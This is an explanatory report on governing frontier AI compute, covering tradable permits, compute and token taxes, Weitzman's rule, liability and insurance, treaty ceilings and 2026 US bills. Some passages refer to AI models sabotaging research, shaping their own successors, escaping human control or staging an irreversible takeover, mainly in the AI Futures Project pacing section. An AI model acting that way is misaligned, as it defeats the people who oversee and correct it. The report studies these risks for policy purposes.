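Proponents' best evidence that scarce compute makes developers more efficient is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American export controls restricted its access to the best chips, and it found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. This is encouraging if the aim is to reduce emissions, but it is a warning for a cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, because scarcity pushed a developer to get more capability from each unit of compute.

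The scheme would do little about catastrophic risk. A company could train a dangerous model without any permits, and a company short of permits for serving customers could switch its chips to training. Bornstein and Bedi do expect that weakening the few companies that dominate AI would improve safety somewhat. More competition would leave each company with less power, but it could also enable more companies to build something dangerous.

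### A cap on the growth of chips and robots

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is an AI Futures Project scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and his colleagues present the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and reportedly give something like it a 5–20% chance.

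In the story, AI is automating industry so rapidly that the treaty countries confine AI-run industry to special zones and use permits to limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, plus chips with the combined computing power of 5 billion Nvidia H100s. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

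Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the limit as one doubling a year. They may be referring to the whole economy, which grows by about 85% in 2032–33 in the scenario, rather than to the production of robots and chips.

These caps are very loose by today's standards. At the speed assumed earlier, 5 billion H100s could repeat the training of Llama 3 405B about every 19 seconds. The caps would slow an economic boom, giving workers and governments more time to adjust. They would also leave a country that abandoned the treaty with fewer robots to rebuild its chip factories. The plan relies on other rules to control training, including a gradually rising ceiling on capability that nobody can pay to exceed.

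The revenue from permits matters as much as the limit. In the scenario, permit sales fund a dividend for every citizen, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year today. Divided among about 350 million people, that is roughly $46,000 each, close to the scenario's $45,000 dividend for 2032. A government whose citizens lived on this money would be under pressure to sell more permits whenever doing so increased total revenue.

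The permit price is hard to predict. A robot that replaced two workers, each paid $50,000 a year, would earn back a $200,000 permit in two years, before running costs, so firms might bid much more. But wages would probably fall as robots spread, so each robot would save its owner less.

Governments would enforce the treaty mainly by tracking chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, explains that chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to publish the size of their training runs. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this to American controls on addictive medicines, which burden doctors and patients with paperwork but have not made the sedative Xanax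 expensive. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. That may be right for registration and inspection, but a binding cap would add the price of a permit.

Robots would be harder to count than advanced chips. Regulators would first have to define a robot and decide whether a driverless lorry or an automated warehouse is one. Dividing the cap between countries would be harder still. China would lose some of its lead in robots if each country's cap depended on its population, while the United States would object to a cap based on the robots each country already has. Within the United States, one party might demand a low cap to protect jobs and the other a high one to increase wealth. The cap might also come too late for many workers if machines replace them before 2032.

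These disputes could delay the more urgent parts of the treaty. Negotiators could make a delay less likely by leaving robots for a later agreement, since the number of robots will matter less at the start than it will a few years later.

The plan treats ordinary phones and computers separately. Alexander reports an estimate that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers to train one frontier model, which would be almost impossible to do in secret. If production were heading for about twice its current level, however, governments might cap the number of new consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits for them. On current trends, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven boom could make this happen sooner. Chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI would be exempt. Buyers would pay more for a laptop but would not need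 a licence.

Most published criticism concerns the plan's premises rather than its permits. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set self-interest aside. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds its economics unconvincing even if one accepts its view of the technology. Both objections matter for the permits, because the caps depend on the treaty and the $200,000 price depends on the boom. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research published the day after the plan, acknowledges that the group is still very uncertain about the future of AI and the best strategy.

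### Limits without trading

Other proposals restrict compute without creating a market. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, mentions cap-and-trade for FLOP as an idea in circulation and calls for pilot projects. But the example it develops is a licence that would require developers to register any training run above a size such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps complete a risk assessment, before starting it. The licence would not cap total compute, so developers would have no shares to trade.

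*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop anyone from training a dangerously powerful system. It combines export controls, licences and limits on chip production with tamper-proof limits on the number of operations. Trading would defeat that purpose if it let a developer buy enough permits to train such a system.

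Of these schemes, Christoph's comes closest to a permit for risk, but it still multiplies the risk weight by compute. Even with a risk weight of 20, a narrow model that used 0.01 units of compute would need only 0.2 permits, and it would probably fall below the threshold anyway. A scheme based on assessed hazard alone could require permits for that model's full hazard. But it would need an agreed unit of dangerous capability, and the regulator would have to find small models that nobody had reported.

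## The case for a tax or liability instead of a cap

A tax can produce the same cuts as a permit market at the same cost. In the earlier example, a cap of 90 units led to a permit price of $18 million. A tax of $18 million per unit of training compute would lead Alder, Birch and Cedar to make the same cuts.

The tax is simpler to run. Developers know in advance what a unit will cost and don't have to find a seller. Under the cap, a rich developer could leave its rivals short by buying 60 of the 90 permits and using only half of them, but under a tax any rival can train as much as it can pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) adds that companies already file tax returns and governments already audit them. In the United States, a tax can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills may need a larger one.

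The tax would raise $1,620 million, as would an auction at the same price. That is six times the cost of the cuts, so developers would probably oppose the tax more strongly than free permits. The government could reduce their opposition by giving each developer a tax-free allowance of 30 units and a refund for any unused units. Each developer would then be as well off as under free permits.

The main drawback of a tax is that the government cannot be sure how much training it will prevent. If cuts cost twice as much as expected, the three developers would cut 15 units instead of 30 and use 105.

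### Weitzman's rule

Whether that uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about cost is the subject of the best-known paper on the choice. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considered a regulator that must fix either a price or a quantity before it knows what cutting will cost. Firms learn the true cost later and respond to it. He found that, to a close approximation:

advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

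Here σ² is the variance (the average squared error) of the regulator's estimate of marginal abatement cost. With each further unit cut, that cost rises by *c* and the marginal benefit falls by *b*. A positive result favours a tax and a negative one favours a cap.

Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be $2 million a unit too high or too low, so the variance is 4, and let *c* be 2. If cutting costs $2 million a unit more than expected, developers under a tax cut one unit fewer, which brings their marginal cost back down to the tax rate. Cutting that unit would have cost them, on average, $1 million more than the tax.

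Whether society gains or loses depends on *b*. If *b* is 1, cutting that unit would have been worth $0.5 million more than the tax, so skipping it saves $0.5 million overall. If *b* is 5, cutting it would have been worth $2.5 million more than the tax, so skipping it loses $1.5 million. The gain or loss is the same when cutting is cheaper than expected and developers cut one unit too many. The formula gives the same answers, +0.5 and −1.5.

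Errors in estimating the harm do not appear in the formula because they affect both policies equally, unless the harm and the cost of cutting rise and fall together. Suppose that whatever raises the cost of a cut by $2 million also raises the harm from each unit of training by $1 million. With *b* at 1, the tax's advantage of $0.5 million becomes a disadvantage of $0.5 million. This may well be true of AI, since a breakthrough that makes training more profitable could also make the resulting models more dangerous. A tax would then allow the most extra training when the models are most dangerous.

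A tax also does badly when *c* is small, because developers then respond strongly to small errors. If *c* were 0.5 and *b* were 1, the same $2 million error would change the cut by four units, and the tax would do $4 million worse than a cap. Weitzman thought that prices could be a disastrous choice more often than quantities, and that planners unsure of both slopes would often be wise to choose a quantity. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either slope for training compute.

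However, he also showed that prices gain an advantage when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, since a single price shifts work to the producers with the lowest costs. But he was comparing a price with a separate quota for each producer. Tradable permits shift work in the same way, so his argument gives little reason to prefer a price to a permit market.

He also pointed out that the choice would not matter if the regulator could continually revise its instructions. A compute tax that an agency could change every month would therefore be much less risky than one that only a new law could change.

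The rule may favour a different policy for a single country than for the world. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended it to governments that affect one another and found that, when their uncertainties are independent, each does best to compare its own two slopes, *b* and *c*. Suppose *b* is 5 and *c* is 2 for the world, which favours a cap. A country that suffers a quarter of the harm has a *b* of 1.25, so if its *c* is also 2, it would prefer a tax.

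### A threshold that nobody can locate

Many people who worry about AI suspect that the danger rises sharply beyond some level of training. If so, Weitzman's *b* is very large near that threshold, and a cap just below it is much safer than a tax.

Suppose a disaster costing $1.44 billion will happen if total training exceeds a threshold that the regulator knows is between 98 and 102 units. A cap of 98 units would prevent it. A tax of $13.2 million per unit would also bring the three developers down to 98 units if reducing training cost as much as expected. But if it cost twice as much, they would use 109 units and cause the disaster.

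Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 60 and 140 units, with every point equally likely. Each further unit in that range adds a 1-in-80 chance of disaster, or $18 million of expected damage. The expected benefit of cutting is the same for every unit, so *b* is zero and a tax of $18 million per unit is ideal, whatever cutting turns out to cost. To justify a cap, the regulator therefore has to know roughly where the threshold is, not just believe that one exists. Tests of dangerous capabilities would strengthen the case for a cap if they narrowed the range.

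If the disaster did $500 billion of damage, each unit in the wide range would carry $6.25 billion of expected damage, and either policy would have to stop nearly all training above 60 units. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) found something similar for greenhouse gases. Most earlier studies had favoured taxes because they assumed that damage rises in proportion to emissions. When Pizer allowed for catastrophes, both taxes and caps did far better than no policy, and the gap between them was never more than 10%. If the same is true of AI, governments should focus more on making the policy strict enough than on choosing between a tax and a cap.

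### A cap with a price floor and ceiling

A government can also combine a tax with permits. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed issuing permits, paying firms a fixed sum for each unused permit, and charging a fixed penalty for each unit they emit beyond their permits. This keeps the permit price between the payment and the penalty, because no firm will sell a permit for less than the payment or buy one for more than the penalty.

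The table compares a tax of $18 million, a cap of 90 units and a hybrid for the three developers. The hybrid has a cap of 90 units, a price floor of $12 million and a price ceiling of $30 million.

| Cost of cutting | Units used under the tax | Permit price under the cap | Permit price under the hybrid | Units used under the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 60 | 9 | 12 | 80 |
| As estimated | 90 | 18 | 18 | 90 |
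| Twice the estimate | 105 | 36 | 30 | 95 |

*Prices are in millions of dollars.*

The hybrid is a tax if the floor and ceiling are equal, and a cap if the floor is zero and the ceiling is too high for the permit price to reach. A well-chosen hybrid therefore does at least as well as the better of the two. It suits a harm that gets steadily worse as activity rises, because the government allows a little more activity when cutting it is expensive and less when it is cheap.

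The price ceiling is a serious weakness if the harm is irreversible. When reductions cost twice the estimate, developers use five units more than the cap allows. With a pollutant that builds up slowly, the government could issue five fewer permits the following year. But if those five units produced a model that escaped human control, lowering the next year's cap would not help. Developers would also be most willing to pay the ceiling price just after a breakthrough, when the danger might be greatest. The government could limit the number of extra permits it sells, say to five, but the policy would then be a cap of 95 in which the last five permits cost more.

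A price floor carries no such risk, because it can only reduce training. It would also have helped in the sulphur market once allowances became almost worthless. A cap with a price floor and no ceiling seems the best of these combinations for a harm that might be irreversible.

Another way to mix the two is to charge each firm a higher rate the more it emits. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) studied such schemes in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*. The rising rate partly makes up for what the regulator doesn't know, but firms then stop cutting emissions at different marginal costs, which raises the total cost of the cuts. A compute tax of this kind would fall most heavily on the largest developers, giving them a reason to split their training among subsidiaries.

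### Taxes on chips, compute and tokens

The economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, and spending the money on safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the fact that American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

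In a draft of the chapter, Jones ran 10 million simulations and found that the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, though, the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or too hard to reduce. He raises the tax only as a question at the end, and he mentioned it again in an article by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) without working out a rate. One per cent of American GDP is over $300 billion a year, so a GPU tax that funded all of this spending would have to be very large. It would also raise less money the more it discouraged people from buying chips.

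Making compute more expensive could even reduce safety, because developers use compute for safety work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the probability that a developer does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly the results of each kind of work improve as compute increases. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. When developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

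For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads developers to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41%, because the models are less capable and much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of less capable models. The same applies to permits, which also make compute more expensive. A government could exempt safety research from either policy, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

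Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do harm by intensifying the race. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more worried often makes things worse. These results come from computer solutions of a simple model in which nobody can enter or leave the race, so they are more useful as warnings than as guides to setting a subsidy.

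A tax can fall on the use of AI instead of its development. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge, for example 10% of the price, on the tokens a model processes for its final customers. The money would go to the country where the customer is, even if the model runs elsewhere. Cloud companies would first check the number of tokens without inspecting the system. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate, and they would inspect the system itself only as a last resort.

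Irwin and colleagues prefer this tax to one on FLOP because they think it would discourage innovation less. That makes sense for their aim, which is to protect public revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers. But the tax is a poor defence against catastrophe, since a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without owing anything. They acknowledge that people who run a model on their own computers are also hard to tax.

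American politicians, too, have mostly seen AI taxes as a way to raise revenue. Faivre and Cen describe a Senate bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and a data-centre electricity tax that Virginia's lawmakers have approved. They argue that taxes could also pay for the auditors and experts whom other AI rules depend on, but warn that companies may pass the cost on to customers or move to places with lower taxes.

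If a tax is meant to fund safety research, it matters whether the burden falls on customers or on the development of new models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Taking compute from capability research delays both better models and the point at which that research ends and frees its compute for customers. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers therefore loses less value if they would receive more than 63.5% of the compute once capability research ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

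Gan also finds that safety work should start early. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% without a change of policy, taking compute from customers and using it for safety work early lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose about two months' worth of AI services. The percentages depend on assumed risks, and Gan models moving compute directly instead of taxing it. But the result suggests that a token tax and a compute tax could fund the same safety research at very different costs.

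### Liability and compulsory insurance

All these taxes charge for compute, chips or tokens rather than harm. Liability targets harm more directly. A developer that has to pay for whatever damage its model does has a reason to weigh that damage before training, and it would pay as much for a small model as for an equally dangerous large one.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The hypothetical $50 billion company in the first section expected a $1 billion profit from a training run with a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. Full liability would not stop the run, because the owners could lose at most $50 billion, which makes their expected loss only $0.5 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

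Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay a premium up front instead of risking a bill later. An insurer covering all $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion, so the training run would not be worth doing. If better safeguards cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, the premium could fall to $0.5 billion. The developer would then go ahead if the safeguards cost less than the remaining $0.5 billion of profit.

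But no private insurer is likely to be able to pay $500 billion for one accident. If the law required only $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $0.2 billion. Even with the owners' own expected loss of $0.5 billion added, the training run would look profitable. A government could cover the rest for a fee, but that fee would in effect be a tax based on an official's estimate of the risk.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this. Some insurers have written safety codes, inspected their customers and paid for safety research, while others have set premiums too low to win business, or rewarded customers for ticking boxes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but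 only if governments intervene. He recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophes, from one specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. The law would stop developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

A jointly owned insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for any one company's accident, but it would have to price disasters that have never happened. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) is hopeful about insurance but points out that insurers cannot easily see inside the models, and that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses in many industries at once. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having accidents at the same time. Some major insurers have already tried to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

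### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

Liability can also fail to deter a company that is able to pay for all the damage, if its managers underestimate the risk. Suppose the company in the example could pay the full $500 billion, but its managers believed the chance of disaster was 0.1% instead of 1%. They would expect to pay $0.5 billion in damages, so they would still go ahead for the $1 billion profit.

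Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue against simple taxes because developers and regulators may disagree about risk. In their model, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or try it first on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm leads to the right decisions. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less tax than the regulator expects and releases the product too widely.

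Charging a tax in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, solves only part of the problem. A developer's private beliefs affect both how much it values a trial and how much it worries about the harm it would suffer itself. The ideal tax would therefore be higher for optimists, so every developer would pretend to be a pessimist. With a single rate, some developers run trials that are too large and others run trials that are too small.

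Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the number of users in the trial, then approve the product or order its withdrawal once the results are in. This works without anyone knowing what developers believe, and even when developers cannot pay for the harm they cause. It depends on the regulator's view of the risk being sound, because the model uses that view to evaluate every outcome. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer exceeding the limit could achieve the same result, but it would effectively be a ban.

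A developer's optimism about risk weakens a compute tax less than it weakens liability, because the developer owes the tax whether or not it believes in the danger. But optimism still affects who trains, because developers that see little risk have less reason to hold back and will often be willing to pay more for compute than equally capable rivals that are worried. A permit market has the same flaw, since the permits go to the highest bidders.

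*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone is mistaken. The regulator in its model knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause most of it, and chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Under a tax, the worst case is that the keenest buyers are also the most harmful, because they pay the tax and keep buying. The best policy is therefore a ceiling on how much each buyer may use. If the regulator knows that the keenest buyers cause less harm per unit than others, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is better.

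Frontier developers are the keenest buyers of compute, and a unit of compute may well be more dangerous in their hands than when used to train a small model. If so, Kang's result favours a ceiling on each developer's compute over a tax. But it does not favour tradable permits, because a developer could exceed its ceiling by buying permits from others.

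## The case for limits that cannot be traded

A limit that cannot be traded applies to each developer separately, which usually costs more than a permit market would. Supporters think the extra cost is worth paying because some limits are too dangerous for anyone to exceed, the harm from a single breach may be irreversible, and inspectors can check a uniform rule more easily.

### Why the right to cross a danger line should not be for sale

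Permit trading rests on the assumption that it does not matter who uses each unit of compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous if it is trained with more than 50 units, and three developers each hold 30 one-unit permits. Without trading, none of them can build it. With trading, one can buy 21 permits from the others and train the model, even though the total stays within the cap of 90. As with other permits, the highest bidder may also be the developer that sees the least danger.

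Permit markets also tend to check compliance after the activity has taken place, with fines for missing permits. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for harm after it happens. A fine is no use if a model has already escaped human control. But this is mainly an argument for checking developers before they train, and a regulator could also require them to surrender permits in advance. It counts against trading itself only where buying permits would let a developer exceed a safety limit.

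The argument about inspection is weaker within one country than between countries. A flat ban on training above a certain size makes any larger run a breach, but a permit scheme may allow it, so inspectors also need to know how many permits the developer holds. A public register would give them this information at home, but a foreign government that was cheating would have one more excuse. In both cases, most of the work is measuring compute, which is equally difficult with or without trading.

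AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that a compute rule that applies equally to every frontier company gives a government little room to punish one it dislikes. It adds that bribery is easier to expose when the rule is a plain number than when it depends on an official's judgement.

### Four ways to slow every company

That post appeared in August 2026, soon after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, or controlling when developers build models above a given level of capability. The post sets out four options for American companies, starting with the simplest.

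One limit that companies could not trade is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still stockpile data to train on later and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute that a company must devote to certain uses. For example, a company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. The rules would also bar it from buying AI-generated data or training on its customers' data, because a friendly customer could otherwise do part of its research for it.

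Auditors would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, so the group proposes that companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give its rivals much of the benefit. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked. Even with working rules, it assumes that the 25% share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

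A percentage limit also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. In the scenario Gan uses, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. Cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 5% is a tenfold reduction, but after about 20 months the laboratory would have as much compute for that research as before the cut. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the shares, so the government would probably have to keep tightening them.

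The third option is an age limit. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its own successor. It would also slow progress most if AI were speeding up research quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. The group recommends using either the age limit or the minimum shares, but not both.

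The fourth is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period, and the government would average their estimates and set a maximum. The group thinks this would be the best option if done well, since a company could move faster by becoming safer. It would also slow companies most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest, whereas most of the extra time from fixed shares comes earlier. But it relies on judgement instead of a plain number, so companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could press them for high ones. The evaluation organisation METR already publishes reports on the risks at several companies, but the reports do not put a number on the risk.

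### How 40% in total becomes 1% a month

In the AI Futures Project's example of the risk ceiling, AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of a takeover along the way. The group supposes that with the ceiling, the United States could cut that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

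If each company's monthly risk is *r* and the period lasts *n* months, the chance of getting through it without a takeover is:

(1 − r)³ⁿ = 0.6

With *r* at 1%, *n* is about 17 months. Adding up the monthly risks would give 51% instead of 40%, because it would count some disasters twice.

But the ceiling is meant to slow companies down, and 17 months is slightly less than the 18 months the full-speed version takes. The group thinks American rules alone could gain at most a year or so. If the period lasted 30 months, a 1% ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling closer to 0.6%.

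The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If a fourth company joined the other three and also ran a 1% risk each month, the total over 17 months would rise from 40% to about 50%. A ceiling on each company therefore does not limit the total, whereas a permit scheme would require the newcomer to buy its share from the others.

The group acknowledges that even 1% a month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

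### What would change if companies could trade these limits

A pause leaves nothing to trade, because every company's allowance is zero.

The risk ceiling would be the easiest limit to turn into permits. If three companies each had a limit of 1% a month, one could buy the other two companies' permits and run a risk of 3% a month. If the assessors were right, the total risk would hardly change, and keeping to it would cost less.

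Trading is dangerous if the assessors underestimate one company's risk. Suppose the true risk is three times their estimate. With fixed ceilings, the three companies' real risks are 1%, 1% and 3%, or about 5% in total. If the misjudged company buys all the permits, the total rises to about 9%. It may well be the highest bidder, since each permit lets it do three times as much as the assessors intended.

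Trading the 5% shares for capability research could speed up the leading company even if the assessors made no mistakes. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. If one of three equal companies bought the other two's shares, it would triple its research compute and advance about 1.7 times as fast. The total compute spent on capability research would stay the same, but the most capable model would arrive sooner. The two sellers would have stopped racing, however, which could make the buyer more willing to spend time on safety.

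A minimum age for models used to design their successors makes little sense as a tradable permit, because one company's use of an 18-month-old model does not offset the danger of another company using a brand-new one.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Minimum shares also determine which uses lose compute to safety research. In Gan's reference laboratory, customers receive 45% of the compute, so a rule that gave them 70% and safety 25% would take all the added compute from capability research.

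In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's example, it is instead better to take the compute from customers. Doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance at full speed is only 25%. Also letting the regulator slow capability research would reduce the risk by less than one further percentage point, given the model's limits on delay and on what customers can lose. Slower research gives safety work more time, but people also spend longer using models that are already dangerous.

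These inputs are assumptions, and Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The advice also varies between laboratories. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety when more than about 64% of a laboratory's compute spending goes on something other than paying customers. The 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory suggest that its figure is at least 73%. If laboratories differ widely on this measure, a single set of shares will suit some of them badly.

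### Ceilings in treaty drafts and quotas for countries

Several people have proposed an international ceiling on the compute used to train any one model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above an agreed threshold. In *Taking control*, written for Britain's AI Safety Summit that year, Miotti recommended a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute used to train ChatGPT. Only one multinational laboratory could exceed it. Developers somewhat below the ceiling would have to show that their systems were safe, rather than regulators having to show that they were dangerous.

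*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is very low by current standards. Training Llama 3 405B took 38 times as much compute, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving. To limit that improvement, they would also restrict some research on algorithms.

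They would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²². A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring but would take years to reach the ceiling.

Although Miotti calls the ceiling a "cap", it applies to each model separately, like the legal thresholds described earlier. A regulator could add a tradable limit on total training compute, but selling permission to exceed the ceiling would defeat the treaty's purpose. No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign one.

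The United States briefly planned quotas for whole countries. Under its AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, companies could send advanced chips fairly freely to 18 close allies and hardly at all to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Most other countries each had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. India and Switzerland had the same quota, and neither had a way under the rule to sell unused quota to the other.

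The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying, so the rule provides no evidence of how well country quotas work. It would also have limited where chips went without limiting how many existed or what their owners trained.

### American bills and the White House accord

Several bills proposed in the United States in late 2026 would let the federal government license models or block them, but none would create a market for permits. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes licences, not tradable permits, despite its headline.

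| Measure | Main power or duty | Limit on speed or quantity | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before a model's release | None | Senate bill, announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal evaluators inside companies, power to block models | Regulator could limit growth in capability or inputs | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, federal approval for other advanced AI | Pause until new rules are ready | Proposed 23 September, not passed |
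| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut systems down | Emergency orders only | In a House committee |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | None | Voluntary, signed by six companies |

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system in which independent organisations test the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

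The SAFE draft comes closer than MONITOR to a limit on quantity. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what they put into developing them, which could include compute. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. By then, a 60-day or even a nine-month limit might have applied to several generations of models. The draft's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, stressed in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that states could add their own safeguards.

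The strictest bill is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a definition so wide that some people would say existing models already meet it. The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and could review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist.

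A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, even though the breach that preceded it involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats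 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in Congress on what a final law should include.

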